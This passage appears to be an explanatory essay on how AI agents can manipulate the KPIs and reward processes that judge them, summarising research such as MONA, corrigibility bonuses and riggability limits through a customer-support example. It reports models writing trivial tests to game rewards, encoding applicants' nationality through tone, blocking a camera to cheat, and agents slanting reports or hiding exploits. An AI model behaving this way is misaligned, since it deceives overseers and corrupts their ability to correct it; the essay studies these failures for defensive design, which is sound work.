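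Suppose the closure KPI is in force and the support agent would score 10 after a straight report, or 9 after a slanted one, if it refused the committee's revision. If it accepts the revision, it gets the same score plus the bonus. For any bonus above zero, its best choice is to give a straight report and accept the revision.

Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal without loss of performance, if an agent's goals affect outcomes only through its actions. It produced the intended behaviour in experiments on small grids. In another test, a prompt based on the idea made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

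The method needs an estimate of what would have happened after a refusal, and the company can rarely check that estimate because the agent nearly always accepts. Hudson also warns that the agent has no strict reason to avoid blocking updates when blocking them has no downside for it. A company using this method would therefore still want to penalise slanting.

### Ending the reward before the committee meets

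An agent that gets no credit for next quarter's reward gains nothing by influencing next quarter's KPI. Suppose the support agent loses 4 points by slanting its report but expects to gain 3.2 points for each quarter under the chosen KPI. It reports straight if only one quarter counts, because 3.2 is less than 4, and slants if two quarters count, because the gain rises to 6.4. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for settings with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the average reward after influence is higher than the best average without it, influence is always optimal over a long enough horizon.

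But a very short-sighted agent won't do anything useful that takes time to show results. To address this, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, regardless of what actually happens later.

One experiment with MONA comes close to KPI choice. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, and then for code that passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests when the code passed, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its code scored well on those tests and badly on a separate set that it hadn't written. With MONA, the model got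 the same rewards, but its tests earned no credit for the code's later performance. Its code scored lower on the model's own tests and higher on the separate set than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning.

So training can teach a model to write easier criteria for itself when the later reward counts, and this effect can disappear when that reward is ignored. The experiment had only two steps and no operators to persuade, so it provides little evidence of how easily an agent could influence a committee.

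The overseer's approval must not depend on results either. In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. MONA prevented this, except when the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model did with the rewritten text.

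An operator would make the same mistake by approving the agent's report because the following quarter went well, or by asking analysts to forecast the agent's score. Farquhar and colleagues warn that forecasters might correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that it came from something nobody wanted. The operator should instead judge whether the report would help a committee make a good decision, before seeing what the committee does.

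It may be hard to find an approver who is good enough. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits a third experiment, in which an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA led to none and to the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. That version used ideal approval, calculated from a policy known to be good. Heath replaced it with approval from a classifier trained on examples. The best such agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

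Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each set-up once. More training might have taught them to do the task, or to cheat. An agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe. The result is mainly a warning to companies that an approver can stop an agent from gaming its KPI by stopping it from learning much.

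Farquhar and colleagues accept that even with good approval, the agent can't learn strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see. In 2025, they thought the systems of the time probably didn't need the method, and they recommended better monitoring first. The method also can't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that looked up the expected answers. If a company treats a whole quarter as one step, the agent could write the slanted report and benefit from it within that step.

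A short horizon can even lead an agent to exert influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that shows clickbait when it looks only one step ahead, because the clicks come now and users lose trust later. It would stop if it looked further ahead. Similarly, an agent rewarded for the approval each weekly report receives might exaggerate every week, even though the committee would eventually stop believing it.

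### Keeping the agent away from the evidence

A simpler remedy is to split the rewards between agents, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot illustrates. If the robot is rewarded only for checking ages, it gives wristbands to people who look old enough, and if it is rewarded only for serving drinks, it serves only people who have wristbands. It gains by giving everyone a wristband only when it has both rewards, and then it earns 0.99 per customer instead of about 0.50. Two robots with separate rewards, one at the door and one at the bar, would each do their job properly.

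A company can likewise have the support agent answer tickets while an analyst or another AI system writes the report for the committee. The support agent then can't choose what the committee reads first. This only works if the writer's reward doesn't depend on how well the support agent does next quarter. The loan experiment shows the risk, because the model that rewrote the applications learned to signal to a copy of itself even though that copy was fixed. A team bonus that covers both the analyst and the support agent could have the same effect.

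Even with separation, the agent can influence the committee through its work, by holding back output to keep the next target down or deliberately doing badly in a trial of the KPI it would rather avoid. The company also loses what the agent knows. A support agent that reads every complaint may be the first to notice why customers are leaving, which an analyst who sees only totals might miss. One compromise is to let the analyst ask the agent a fixed set of questions and check a random sample of its answers against the original messages.

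Most companies should probably start with separation, because it doesn't require estimating how the committee would have behaved or changing the agent's training. It also makes some of the other remedies easier to use. For instance, an overseer who must approve a report without seeing its results has an easier job when the agent being rewarded didn't write the report.

### Which version of the committee should count?

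All of this assumes the company knows whose standards the agent should serve. A committee that favours closure in January may favour retention by December, partly because of what the agent has shown it, and would then judge the same year's work differently. Hudson wants to ensure that an agent allows its goal to change, while Carroll and colleagues ask which of the changing goals it should pursue. Carroll and colleagues write mostly about individuals, but suggest that their framework could also describe a group's changing preferences.

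They compare eight possible objectives. Applied to a KPI committee, these are:

| Objective | Whose standards judge the agent's work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each quarter's committee judges that quarter | The agent gains by changing the committee's standards |
| Final reward | December's committee judges the whole year | The committee's earlier objections count for nothing |
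| Initial reward | January's committee judges the whole year | The company can't benefit from what it learns |
| Natural shifts | The committee as it would have developed without the agent | The company gives up any improvement the agent could bring |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each quarter's committee, but the agent may not affect how its standards develop | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
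| Myopic reward | The present committee judges only the present step | The agent neglects later costs and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A standard that the company declares to be correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the committee must find the agent at least as good as no agent | Often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues show that final reward can make manipulation worthwhile even for an agent that looks only one step ahead, because an evaluator whose preferences the agent has changed looks back and approves of the change. Final reward is still attractive because people often judge better with hindsight.

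The last objective is the paper's own proposal. It counts a policy as unambiguously desirable if no reachable version of the evaluator would prefer inaction. Among such policies, the agent picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Suppose a committee that favours closure would rate a plan of only closing tickets at 10, and one that favours retention would rate it at −3. They would rate a mixed plan at 4 and 1 respectively, and both would rate inaction at 0. The mixed plan qualifies, but the ticket-closing plan doesn't because the retention committee would prefer inaction. If that committee disliked the mixed plan's hasty replies enough to rate it at −1, only inaction would be left.

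A version of the committee counts as reachable if some policy of the agent could bring it about. That includes versions that only manipulation could produce, so a useful plan can be rejected for failing one absurd but reachable standard. A company would have to exclude such versions, which requires deciding which ways of changing a committee's mind are legitimate.

The mathematics is not enough to make that decision. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in the story about Bob and the conspiracy theories could also describe a different story, in which the influence seems welcome. A committee that comes to favour retention after reading a careful study may look the same in the formalism as one that comes to favour closure after reading a slanted report.

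Unlike Bob, a company can write down in advance what its KPIs are for. If the board states that the support team exists to solve customers' problems, the committee can use that purpose to justify each revision, and an auditor can ask whether the new KPI serves it better. This is a privileged standard, and the board could choose a bad one, but it can choose before the agent arrives and need not make the agent maximise it. The myopic option is then probably the most practical for the agent's reward. Each quarter's KPI applies to that quarter's work, and people watch for the later harms that the agent ignores.

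### Allowing a little riggability

If operators must be able to revise KPIs, a company might settle for a limit on how far the agent can push them. Armstrong and colleagues define a quantity that could serve as the measure. For two policies π and π′, it is the difference between the expected reward functions they lead to:

D(π, π′) = Σ P(h_n | π, ξ) e_ρ(h_n) − Σ P(h_n | π′, ξ) e_ρ(h_n), with both sums taken over the complete histories h_n.

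In an unriggable process, D is zero. They don't use D to define a weaker condition, but one natural choice is to require that D never exceeds a fixed number of points on any history, for any two policies and from any stage of the process. For slanted and straight reports, D is 0.4 (R_C − R_T), which is 3.2 points on every history. In this example, slanting is worthwhile exactly when D is larger than the 1 point the agent loses by slanting, so a limit of 1 point would remove the incentive to slant.

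A limit in points is more useful than a limit on probabilities, because it gives little weight to shifts that barely change the reward. For example, an agent's reward might be the number of tickets minus the target. If the agent shifts 40 percentage points of probability from a target of 41 tickets to a target of 40, D is only 0.4.

The company can meet the limit by giving the committee's choice only part of the weight. Suppose 70 per cent of the agent's score comes from a sealed mixture of closure and retention in equal parts, and 30 per cent from whichever KPI the committee picks. D then falls to 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96. A straight report is still worth 6 and a slanted one is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8.2 = 5.96, so the agent reports straight.

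This weakens good revisions as much as bad ones. If the agent finds its canned reply, the committee can drop closure from its own 30 per cent, but closure still makes up 35 per cent of the score until the seal expires. A company could reduce this problem with a sealed list of replacements and a rule that lets operators withdraw a broken KPI at once. The agent could then affect when a KPI is withdrawn but not which one replaces it. It would still have a reason to hide an exploit if the next KPI on the list were harder.

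Small amounts of influence can also add up. Suppose D is at most 0.5 points at each quarterly review, but the agent designs one dashboard that the committee uses for four reviews. The agent might gain up to 2 points from an act that loses it 1 point. The limit should therefore cover everything that one act can affect. The limit also doesn't detect the inverted chart, where D is zero before anyone knows demand, so the auditor still has to compare each KPI with the facts.

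The limit also has to be lower than what the agent loses by exerting influence. If that loss is close to zero, even a 1 per cent weight on the committee's choice is too much. The company can increase the loss through audits. If auditors check one report in ten and deduct 20 points for a slanted one, the agent loses 2 points on average by slanting a report, and the committee's choice can carry up to 62 per cent of the weight before slanting becomes worthwhile. If the choice lasts for four quarters, this falls to about 15 per cent. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every slanted report they check, so the committee's freedom to revise KPIs depends on how well the auditors can detect slanting.
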